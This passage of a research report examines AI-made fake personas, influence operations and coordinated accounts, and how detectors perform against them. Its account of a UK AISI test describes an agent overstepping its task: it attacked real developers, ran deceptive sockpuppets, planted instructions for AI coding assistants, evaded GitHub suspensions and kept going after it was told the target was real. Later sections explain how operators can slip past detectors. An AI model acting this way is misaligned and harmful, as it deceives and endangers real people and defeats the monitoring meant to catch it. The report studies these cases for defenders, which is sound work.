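3. The attorney then demanded money first, such as a 15% "service fee" or a deposit to activate an account. The victim had to pay in cryptocurrency and send a screenshot as proof.

The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate their conversations with victims, and asked for replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. Some also used it to make attorney registration records and a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. The provider had a record of the request for the card, which a victim might have received after asking for proof of a licence.

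OpenAI's investigators also used checks that the victims could have made themselves. They found no evidence that the firms had state licences, and some of the street addresses did not appear to exist. The scammers sometimes used the same attorney at several supposedly separate firms, so a search for the attorney's name could have linked the firms. Much the same weaknesses exposed Commonwealth Legal.

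Messages that the scammers pasted into ChatGPT suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers impersonated have issued public warnings.

### Veterans who were only a logo

An invented organization can be much smaller than IBI. In a case OpenAI named "Uncle Spam" in June 2025, users in a China-origin operation had ChatGPT make logos for fictitious groups and people, including one for "Veterans for Justice". A Bluesky account used that logo, and the operation created other personas of US veterans critical of the administration. It also wrote posts for and against tariffs. Readers would have had little to check, because a small campaign group may have only a logo and a social media account.

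OpenAI began investigating the operators after a lead from Meta, which had written about them in 2022 and noted that they typically posted during the working day in China. By 2025 the operators were asking ChatGPT for the best times to post. If they followed the advice, that pattern would disappear from their public posts, but OpenAI would have a record of the question.

The same report covers three other invented organizations, among them a newsroom called Focus Lens News and a consultancy called Visionary Advisory Group. The users told ChatGPT that these were fronts for gathering intelligence. The evidence visible to outsiders was weaker. Several supposed journalists at the newsroom also claimed to work for the consultancy. The consultancy said it was in Turkey, but the contact page on its English website had a menu item in Chinese.

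### Grading an operation's reach

Providers usually grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One is activity in one community on one platform. Category Two is activity on several platforms, with little sign that anyone else picks up the material. Category Three is activity on several platforms with some signs of a real audience. In Category Four, mainstream media carry the material.

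| Operation | Audience the provider found | Category |
|---|---|---|
| French agency's news sites | Little engagement from real readers | Two |
| "Uncle Spam" | Little authentic engagement | Two |
| Invented news in Bangladesh | No sign of spread beyond the accounts that posted it | Three |
| IBI | Few views for posts, but 10,000–20,000 followers for each Telegram channel | Three (lower end) |
| Rybar | 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel | Three (top end) |
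| "Manuel Godsin" articles | About 3,000 followers on the largest Facebook page, plus articles on African news sites | Four (low end) |

The category mostly reflects where the material spread, so it is a poor guide to how many people saw it. Rybar ranks below the "Manuel Godsin" operation, although its audience was hundreds of times larger, because OpenAI did not see mainstream outlets carry Rybar's posts. Godsin was an invented academic whose name appeared on 53 articles, most of them about African politics, and several news sites published work under his name.

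Companies also apply the scale differently. Anthropic put the Bangladesh operation in Category Three because it found matching videos on several channels, though it found no evidence of a wider audience. Under OpenAI's definition, the operation would be closer to Category Two.

### One operator's working day

The most detailed record of how much work one person can hand to a model comes from a lone Russian speaker who accidentally left his infrastructure exposed, along with the contents of his working environment. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes what researchers found there, including his conversations with Google's Gemini, which they could read without any logs from Google. The researchers give conflicting dates. They say they discovered the infrastructure in May 2026, but also that they first reported the research to subscribers in February, and they describe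 a chatbot he launched in April.

The man posed as an "American Patriot" on a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers, which he used for cryptocurrency fraud. In one session of about 16 hours, Gemini moved his control server to a new machine, fixed the faults that followed, tested 40 access keys he had probably stolen from paying Gemini users, and wrote a program to switch between them. It then set up email tools and an anonymous connection, saved his credentials in a file and analysed the channel's past posts. By the end, he had a system that turned news stories into posts in the voice of an American veteran. He could approve each post or let the system publish by itself.

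He then stopped for about nine hours, probably to sleep. When he came back, the system had posted every 20 minutes all night and had mixed Russian slang into the English. He complained to Gemini, which in one conversation stopped the posts between 3 and 6 a.m. US Eastern time and moved most posts to the late morning and afternoon. This removed the round-the-clock posting that outside investigators might have used against him.

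He still chose the victims and noticed the errors. The results were modest for so much automation. He cracked 29 administrator accounts on websites, broke into at least one company and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet, but his plan to sell a new token brought in almost nothing. The channel's 17,000 subscribers can't be credited to AI, because the channel was more than four years old when he began using AI. He also ran one main persona, so the case shows one person doing a team's work rather than inventing a team.

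Trend Micro counted 73 keys that were probably stolen. His work could therefore have looked to Google like that of dozens of separate customers, which would remove the main advantage of provider logs. Google might still have connected the keys through repeated instructions or network addresses. The article includes no response from Google.

Other operators deliberately split their activity across accounts. The Bangladesh operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and a malware developer described by OpenAI opened a new ChatGPT account for each conversation. The companies caught both, but operators who avoided detection this way would not appear in a report.

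### What the provider can't see

Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical. Published cases probably also overrepresent operators who reveal too much in conversation. Three Iranian users disguised their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation. A worker at a Cambodian scam operation asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". Someone who asks only for ten staff biographies for a consulting firm's website reveals much less, and genuine web designers make the same request. When software writes the requests, as with the AI agent that invented its own supporters in open-source software, the records may contain no instruction to deceive.

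Providers also have an interest in which cases they publish. In June 2026, OpenAI published a report on Chinese campaigns against American data centres and OpenAI itself, although it found little engagement and graded the activity Category One. The campaigns may be real but still get more attention than their reach deserves, because one of their targets wrote the report.

Outsiders rarely see the prompts or account records. There is a good privacy reason for this, since the logs can contain victims' conversations, but it means other investigators can check only the public parts of a case. For example, Vanguard reports that analysts at Code for Africa verified OpenAI's findings about Godsin. Some companies also help outsiders by sharing technical details. Meta says in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it continues to post threat indicators for researchers on GitHub. Brandt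 wants AI companies to report regularly, as social media companies do. That would make it harder for them to publish only the convenient cases, though readers would still have to trust the company about who typed the prompts.

An operator can also use several models. The user behind the Godsin articles wrote text with ChatGPT and seems to have made some images with Gemini, so neither company had the whole record. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The model refused, but later that month the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, but its models did not appear to have generated them. If the user had edited the report elsewhere, OpenAI might never have learned that the campaign had gone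 ahead.

Open-weight models leave even less to find, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where the provider has no account to ban and no prompts to read. The same Chinese user's reports mention local experiments with models including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm that these took place. Staff biographies and sales emails do not need the strongest model, so a careful operator of a fabricated consultancy would lose little by switching to an open-weight one. Investigators would have to work from the website, the company's registration and the people it dealt with.

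Many operators have not switched to locally run models. The two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT to attack American AI, even though China's strategy for such operations emphasises local models. OpenAI does not know why they chose ChatGPT.

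## Invented contributors in open-source software

Anyone can read open-source software and propose changes to it, and often a single unpaid maintainer decides which changes to accept. Maintainers know most contributors only by username, and they can't see the connection records or AI companies' logs that link accounts in other settings. In each of the two cases described here, a maintainer dealt with several apparently unconnected people whose accounts seem to have been run by one operator. In both, someone noticed the harmful code or its effects before anyone had shown that the people were invented.

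### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to its maintainer, Lasse Collin. Other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control, and he eventually let Jia Tan publish new versions. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024, contained a backdoor, hidden code that would have let its operator into other people's computers.

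Andres Freund, who found the backdoor, develops the database PostgreSQL and is not a security analyst, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*. Over several weeks he had noticed that remote logins on a development version of Debian, a kind of Linux, took slightly longer and used a lot of processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he writes that he first suspected Debian's copy of XZ Utils but then traced the problem to the original software.

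Once Freund had the bad code, he could trace it to the account that had added it without knowing who Jia Tan was. In a passage quoted in Delalande's reply on the same mailing list (2024), Freund reasons that either the contributor was directly involved or somebody had broken into the contributor's computer. He thought a break-in was less likely because the contributor had discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists. The discovery also gave people a reason to recheck the persona's other work, and Delalande hoped that recent Linux kernel changes involving the same person would get extra scrutiny.

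The evidence linking Jia Tan to the accounts that pressured Collin is weaker. It is mostly that their complaints suited Jia Tan and that the accounts did little else, but real users of free software also write impatient messages.

### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran seven models as agents on simulated computer networks, where each had to break in and find a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents acted against real people and organisations.

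| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs, but this figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's long effort and the runs influenced one another. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* describes how agents in separate runs found a login credential that another agent had left in public, took over that agent's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, and left one another instructions there. Several agents were therefore using one account, the reverse of a sockpuppet network, in which one operator runs several accounts.

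The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the public internet for words from the fictional setting and happened to find two real developers and a network-scanning program called myNetwork. It wrongly concluded that the simulated network would install the program's next release. It then proposed a change to myNetwork that hid malware behind an ordinary bug fix. It also sent emails and files to the developers under invented names, and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that read a bug report.

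Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware while looking for projects to work on (Reuters, 2026). When he posted a warning, the account that had proposed the change, miraholt31, insisted that the change was harmless. A second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, agreed. The agent ran both accounts. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), it planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

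Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether his accusation was unfair. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude to help him evaluate it, and both checks confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer then rejected the change.

AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution because it saw only a few events under very specific conditions, and the public can't use the models in this configuration. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people outside the test. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, an error in the instructions also ruled out the intended way into the simulated network, which may have pushed the agents to look elsewhere. But AISI says that in some runs the agent behaved this way even with the correct instructions. Willison, a software developer, was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers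 attacked real targets. Those conditions explain the hacking better than they explain the Lena Brandt persona, which no person had asked for, unlike the personas in most of the AI companies' misuse reports.

### What raised the alarm

On 28 July, AISI's security team learned of the attack when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. Demir had probably posted his warning by then, since the agent had argued with him.

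The agent used Tor to get round GitHub's restrictions and disguise the personas' origin, which led AISI to them. AISI could detect the Tor traffic because it was monitoring its own machines. Nobody monitors the outgoing traffic of an operator working from a private computer, and a website can't infer much from a Tor connection because many honest people use Tor for privacy.

After the alert, AISI reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages. Its record therefore includes activity that had raised no suspicion, unlike most records of fabricated personas.

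GitHub's systems blocked some of the agents' accounts, but no published evidence shows that they flagged miraholt31 or Lena Brandt before people reported them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reproduces the agent's notes in edited form. According to the notes, GitHub immediately suspended the first two accounts. The agent blamed its throwaway email addresses and signed up with a different kind of address, and the third account survived. That account was probably miraholt31, because the agent planned to propose its code change from it.

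GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the personas under its policies on deceptive behaviour and hacking. Reuters gives no date for the suspensions, and AISI says it notified GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August. In a separate run, GitHub suspended an account after an agent used it to create malicious repositories, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Before the suspension, the agent's code had run inside at least 53 of GitHub's isolated containers. The agent appealed the suspension, posing as a human.

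Immediate suspension tells the operator that something about the account was wrong. The agent changed its email address and tried again. Some journals avoid this problem by not telling authors when software flags a paper, but a site that delays suspending a suspicious account gives it more time to do harm.

### Whether the model thought the people were real

At one stage the agent judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). AISI said in August that it could not tell how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

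Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI investigated further in a study published in October 2026. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change, corrected wording that described real people as simulated, and then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue from each version in a simulated environment, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

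With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It continued the attack anyway, including in all 25 runs that had all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue with the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer, all of them supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also said the maintainer was simulated more often as its attack went on, although Opus 5, another Anthropic model, judged that the new information pointed the other way in 18 of 25 runs.

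The study can't show what Mythos 5 believed, and the model may not have had a settled belief. Its answers changed with the evidence, but its actions changed only when the summary told it not to attack, and not always then. The researchers acknowledge that such instructions would normally be in the prompt, not in a summary. They also rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how the models reached their decisions. AISI is sharing the records with METR, an independent evaluation group, for a separate review.

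The July behaviour recurred in further tests. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most 8% for the other six models. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. Those models were more likely to recognise the scenarios as a test of their conduct, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

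Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning justified its actions. A monitor that searches a company's logs for intent to harm real people may miss a model that calls its targets simulated. But the plan to make Lena Brandt's comment look independent was evidence of deception whether or not the model thought its audience was real, and a monitor could look for such plans.

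Mythos 5 also mistook a real person for a persona, as human investigators could. It most often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project (about 90% of answers). It also cited mentions of AI tools in the maintainer's profile (83%) and changes that the maintainer had proposed and approved within about a minute (45%). Many human programmers now work this way. The project's theme also matched the exercise, but only because the agent had searched for projects on that theme.

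### Checking the code instead of the contributor

Both operators needed to get harmful code into a program, so they couldn't remove that evidence without giving up. An AI agent could have made Lena Brandt more convincing, but her opinion had no effect on what the code did when Demir ran it. A maintainer who can test a contribution should give no weight to an endorsement from an unknown account.

Operators can still hide code from reviewers. Freund found that part of the XZ backdoor was only in the packaged release files, so someone who read every change in the public repository would have missed it. Gooding reports that the agent in the AISI incident wrote some code so that it would not run during automated tests. Reviewers therefore need to examine the version that users will install. Sometimes a simple comparison is enough to reveal a problem. Xygeni reports that in April 2021 a user warned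 the software company Codecov that one of its scripts did not match its published checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents.

Testing is also risky. When Demir ran the malware, the agent briefly gained control of his isolated environment, though it could not get out or steal any credentials. Both discoveries depended on luck. A backdoor that didn't slow logins might not have caught Freund's attention, and Demir was reading the project because he wanted to improve his CV. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

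Good code doesn't prove that its author is honest or even human. Jia Tan's early improvements would have passed a fair code review. Plushcap, summarising a report by the security company Socket, describes an AI agent that used the name Kai Gritun and did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI. Within two weeks of opening an account, it proposed 103 changes to 95 projects, and several maintainers accepted its work. It then offered paid services to maintainers, citing the accepted changes as credentials.

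Many fabricated organizations deliver nothing that anyone can run. A consultancy's client may not find out for years whether its advice was good, and a think tank mostly publishes opinions. Investigators can still check some of their work, as OpenAI did with the International Burke Institute's copied articles. But an invented institute can also publish accurate, original reports. If one operator publishes five such reports with the same conclusion under five institutes' names, a reader will think that five groups reached it independently. Checking the reports would not reveal the deception, because the false claim is about who wrote them.

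## Experiments on recognising AI-made personas and coordinated accounts

Researchers who make the fakes themselves can count every detection error, which investigators of real cases rarely can. But their fakes may differ from those made by someone with something to gain, and a simulated crowd may differ from a real one.

### Judging faces, voices and teammates

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed 315 people a mixture of real photographs and faces made by a generative adversarial network, the kind of generator behind the LinkedIn portraits. The participants classified 48% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Another 219 people, who received training and feedback, reached 59%. People did better with voices in a 2023 study by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, in which 529 listeners caught 73% of the fake speech clips. Speech generators have improved since, so listeners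 would probably catch fewer fakes from current ones.

Written profiles gave results close to those for faces. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions for job, dating and home-rental sites, and they were right 50% to 52% of the time. Participants took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but a model can easily include both.

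Conversation might reveal more than a fixed profile, since people can ask questions and watch the answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 786 adults who worked in groups of three through text chat. The groups did a creative writing task, discussed an ethical dilemma or ranked items for survival. Some groups were all human, some had one AI member, and some had one person working with two AI agents, which makes a small fabricated organization. The researchers did not disclose the agents until the study was over.

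Afterwards each participant judged both teammates as human, AI or "not sure". They labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Participants called a teammate AI 462 times and were right 217 times, or 47%. Since 44% of the teammates were AI, these judgements were only slightly more accurate than labelling teammates AI at random. Participants who scored higher on a test of AI literacy did no better.

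In the groups with one AI member, a statistical model trained on features of the chat messages identified the AI teammate 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It did equally well without data on reply speed. The agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a wider vocabulary and a more positive tone than the humans did. Participants instead mentioned fast replies, fluency and writing that seemed scripted, but these had little to do with who was human.

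The model would probably not reach 95% on an unknown operator's personas. Yan and colleagues tested it on groups it had not seen, but the same researchers had built the agents in all of them, so the model could learn their particular habits. An operator who knew about the function words could prompt personas to use more of them. The result for people also applies only to a setting where they had no reason to be suspicious and, unlike the journalists who exposed fabricated companies, could not look anything up.

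### Detectors of machine-made text and images

Software now recognises unedited AI-written text very well. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a test of two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both detectors classified all 400 correctly. The sample is small, so a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on the 200 human texts. The test was also fairly easy, because the models only continued from the first few words of a human text and nobody tried to disguise the output.

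*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best closed general-purpose models, without special training, detect AI-written text as well as trained detectors do and clearly outperform open-weight models. The closed models had false-positive rates close to zero on 9,687 English documents that the researchers could trust were written by humans. The rates rose on newer articles, but nobody can verify who wrote them, and some may be AI-written.

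The same study distinguishes who wrote a document's prose from who supplied its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) identified both correctly 27% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 59%, and current frontier models 91%. The distinction is useful for office writing, where an employee may decide what to say and let a model write it.

Editing makes detection harder than the headline figures suggest. When Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues ran machine-made text through a paraphrasing model in 2023, the share that the detector DetectGPT caught fell from 70% to 5%, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts. Newer detectors are much stronger, but their developers have to decide how much editing turns a text into an AI text. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, and *Frontier models need only one text* notes that its own benchmarks use a different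 definition. The same label on a lightly edited press release can therefore be correct under one definition and wrong under the other.

Krishna's team also proposed a defence that paraphrasing hardly affects. A provider can store what its model has written and search that store for text with the same meaning as a suspect passage. OpenAI's investigators similarly start with a customer's texts and look for them online. Neither method works if the operator runs a model privately.

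Early detectors often mistook non-native speakers' writing for AI text. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-made, and all seven flagged the same 18. They made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors used predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, but people with limited vocabularies also write predictably.

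Current detectors' near-zero false-positive rates are a large improvement, but a low overall rate can include a high rate for a small group. Suppose 2% of the human texts in a test came from beginners in English, and a detector wrongly flagged a tenth of those texts and no others. Its overall false-positive rate would be 0.2%. A company that hires internationally would want to know the rate for beginners.

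Image detectors also perform worse in use than in tests. Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that had circulated on social media in 2024 and found that the scores of open-source image detectors fell by 45% compared with earlier benchmarks. Commercial tools did better. A detector's results on its own test set are therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a small staff portrait that someone has cropped, compressed and uploaded again.

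### When almost everyone uses AI

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be a poor test for a fabricated company, because genuine firms also use AI to write. If genuine firms used it for 15% of their documents, the share estimated for press releases, a positive result would multiply the odds of fabrication by at most about seven. If every fabricated consultancy sent AI-written proposals and 80% of genuine ones did too, a positive result would multiply the odds by only 1.25.

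This example assumes that fabricated firms never use human-written proposals, which makes a negative result look stronger. In practice, operators can steal human writing. The International Burke Institute's copied articles had real authors, so an accurate detector would have classed most of them as human-written.

These detectors also don't show whether one operator is behind several texts. Research on the fingerprints of language models, such as *SurfacePrint* (2026), which covers typography, could at best identify the model, and millions of people may use the same one. A model also hides most of a writer's own habits, leaving only the operator's choice of subject, message and timing as clues. The closest tests of linking texts to one operator give many AI-written accounts one goal and look for signs of it in their behaviour.

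### Agents that coordinate by themselves

A team led by the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built a small simulated network modelled on X. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, gave ten agents the task of promoting a political candidate and a hashtag. Forty others played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign, with backgrounds taken from real Twitter accounts. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, ran all fifty. The researchers tried three versions, three times each:

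1. The operators knew only the goal.
2. They also knew which accounts were their teammates.
3. They also held a private discussion every five rounds, and another agent turned their proposals into a shared strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
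| Similarity of posts (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what pairs re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Even when the operators didn't know who their teammates were, 82% of their re-shares went to fellow operators, compared with the 18% expected if they had spread them evenly over the 49 other accounts. This was presumably because they looked for posts that served the campaign, and those mostly came from one another. A common goal was enough to produce a visible cluster. The goal also helped make the operators' posts similar, since the same model wrote the ordinary users' posts.

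Orlando and colleagues emphasise that agents that knew who their teammates were did nearly as well as agents that planned together. They write in the main text that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but in the appendix they describe the prompt that names the teammates as including "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the increase from 82% to 96% may therefore come from those instructions rather than from knowing the teammates. People also chose the goal and wrote the prompts, so "without human direction" means only that nobody steered the agents once the campaign had started.

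The experiment measured signals that detectors look for, and the operators would have stood out on all of them, but it didn't test a detector. In their planning sessions, the agents recommended adopting shared key phrases, which makes accounts easier to link. They had no reason to avoid this, because nothing in the simulation removed accounts for acting together. A real operator could tell agents never to re-share one another's posts.

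*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results. According to the article, the researchers advise platforms to watch how accounts behave together, because those signs are detectable even when each post looks natural. That is a reasonable inference for agents like these, but they were not trying to hide.

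### Planting campaigns in real Telegram data

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), two researchers in Greece, tested what happens when the operator does try to hide. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app, had posted between March and August 2025. The channels all covered the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran, or supplied posts to channels that did. The researchers then added invented campaign channels to a copy of the data. They posted nothing to Telegram, and all the rumours were fictional.

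Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. For each channel, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover, in the style of a real channel, and usually four posts that pushed the campaign's story. The researchers made 20 kinds of campaign by varying the wording, timing, size, links and number of posts, and generated each kind three times. They then ran five detectors, most of which build on the method of linking accounts by unusually similar behaviour.

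The scores in the table show how well each detector ranked campaign channels above real ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | What counts as a match | Caught | Missed or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Same text within an hour | Copy-and-paste campaigns (perfect) | Reworded posts (0.36–0.53) |
| Shared links | Same link within an hour | Campaigns that posted a link (perfect) | Campaigns without links (no useful signal) |
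| Synchrony | Posts in the same two-minute periods | Posts within five minutes of one another (0.95–0.97) | Posts spread over six hours (0.42–0.54) |
| Similar wording | Nearly the same words within six hours | Most reworded posts about invented names (0.86–0.93) | Vague rumours (0.74–0.80); campaigns of five channels (0.63) |
| Similar meaning | Nearly the same meaning within six hours, in English or Russian | Every campaign with four story posts a day (1.00) | Campaigns with one story post a day (0.87–0.94) |

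An operator can easily avoid detection based on identical text, shared links or synchronised posting by asking a model to reword each post, leaving out the link and spreading the posts over an afternoon. Detection that compares the meaning of posts is much harder to escape. It revealed campaigns in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, and others in which each channel retold the story in its own voice. This is the best evidence here that giving each persona a different style doesn't hide a common message.

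The scores of 0.87 to 0.94 for quiet campaigns are high but of little practical use. At 0.94, about 6% of the real channels, or roughly 12 of the 195, rank as more suspicious than a typical campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find one campaign channel at most.

The detector's scoring method explains much of this. As cosine similarity does, it measures the tie between two channels by how many of their posts match relative to how much they post. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Suppose each channel in a campaign publishes four story posts and ten cover posts a day, and each story post matches one from every partner while the cover posts match nothing. Each tie is then 4/14, and the channel scores 1.43. With one story post a day, each tie is 1/11 and the score is 0.45. Among the real channels in one week of July 2025, a tenth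 scored above 0.44, so a channel in the quieter campaign would look no more suspicious than those.

By the same arithmetic, a channel could disguise itself more easily by adding cover posts. If it published 45 a day instead of ten, it could keep all four story posts and still score only about 0.41. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test this on the real data, but a model can write the extra posts at almost no cost.

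When the threshold was set to catch 80% of the channels in the quiet campaign with varied voices, the detector also flagged 16.6% of the real channels. For a campaign of ten channels, about 5% of the total, that means 8 correct flags and about 32 flags on real channels. The rate for real channels varied by group. The detector flagged 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups contain only a few channels.

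The channels it flagged mostly relay the same agencies or echo the same state media. The researchers assumed that the real channels were not part of a campaign, but some of the state-aligned ones may well coordinate. Part of the apparent error could therefore be correct detection of unlabelled campaigns.

### The case for looking for unlikely agreement

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue for watching groups instead of single posts. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims in varied words, adapt to reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They worry less about any one false claim than about many seemingly independent voices agreeing, because people tend to adopt what their peers appear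 to believe.

They argue that checking accounts one at a time will fail, because a swarm can give every account its own face, slang and posting hours. But the accounts have to promote the same goal for the operator to benefit, so they recommend that defenders monitor live traffic for "statistically anomalous coordination patterns". Defenders would only have to judge whether the people expressing opinions are independent, not whether the opinions are true.

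If ten institutes each had an even chance of backing a policy and decided independently, all ten would back it about once in 1,000 times, so unanimity would be good evidence of a common cause. That cause may be an operator, but it may also be a shared funder, the same news story or the fact that the policy is sensible. The *Telegram* test ran into this problem with the real channels that relay the same agencies.

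Defenders would therefore do better to look for agreement that shared news doesn't explain, such as several institutes making the same obscure error or dropping a subject in the same week. An operator can remove some of these signs, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate grassroots movements. They also acknowledge that real movements come in bursts and are hard to tell from swarms. They say they aim to make manipulation more expensive and riskier, not to stop all of it.

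Statistical tests can also raise false alarms or miss obvious coordination. In mid-2026 thousands of AI agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI models, used a small German wiki as a message board to pass one another answers to research tasks. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether different agents edited the same page within a day of one another more often than chance would predict. The first result seemed highly significant, with a p-value of about 1 in 2,000, but it was an artefact. The software had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs involved different agents, and no random reshuffling of names could have matched that.

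After the correction, the result reversed. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to their own pages, and edits by different agents were less common than chance would predict. Yet 31.6% of the revisions contained language typical of messages between agents, and many openly relayed answers. Someone relying on the timing test alone would have concluded there was no unusual coordination. Reading the pages worked better than the statistics because these agents made no effort to hide their messages.

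It is uncertain how soon defenders will face swarms of the kind described in *Science*. In January 2026, UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) described full-scale swarms as still theoretical. An October study of Africa, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), called their full capabilities "emerging rather than entrenched". The wiki agents show that large numbers of agents can already cooperate outside a laboratory, though they were working to complete their tasks rather than to sway the public.

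### Simulated crowds are too alike

Schroeder and colleagues want defenders to practise on simulated swarms because so few real ones are available to study. They suggest that simulation "may be the only reliable window" into how swarms behave. The second half of the Telegram study directly tests this idea. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which a language model played 100 of the real channels, using each channel's description, past posts and habits from March to May. Another 20 channels, mostly state media, replayed their real messages.

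Nobody told the simulation's agents that war had broken out between Iran and Israel in June 2025, but they wrote more about it after reading the replayed news. Their daily volume of posts on the conflicts correlated with the real volume at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. However, on the first day of the war, volume rose 10.6-fold in the real channels and only 2.2-fold in the simulated ones.

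The simulation was useless for testing detectors. All five did badly on the campaigns the researchers added to it. The detector that compares meaning scored about 0.6, though it had found the same kind of campaign perfectly in the real data. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the 120 other channels.

The simulated campaign channels published more cover posts, which accounts for some of the drop. The bigger problem was that the agents read the same news and wrote with the same model, so even ordinary simulated channels looked like part of a campaign. The median channel's similarity score was about 40 times higher than in the real data.

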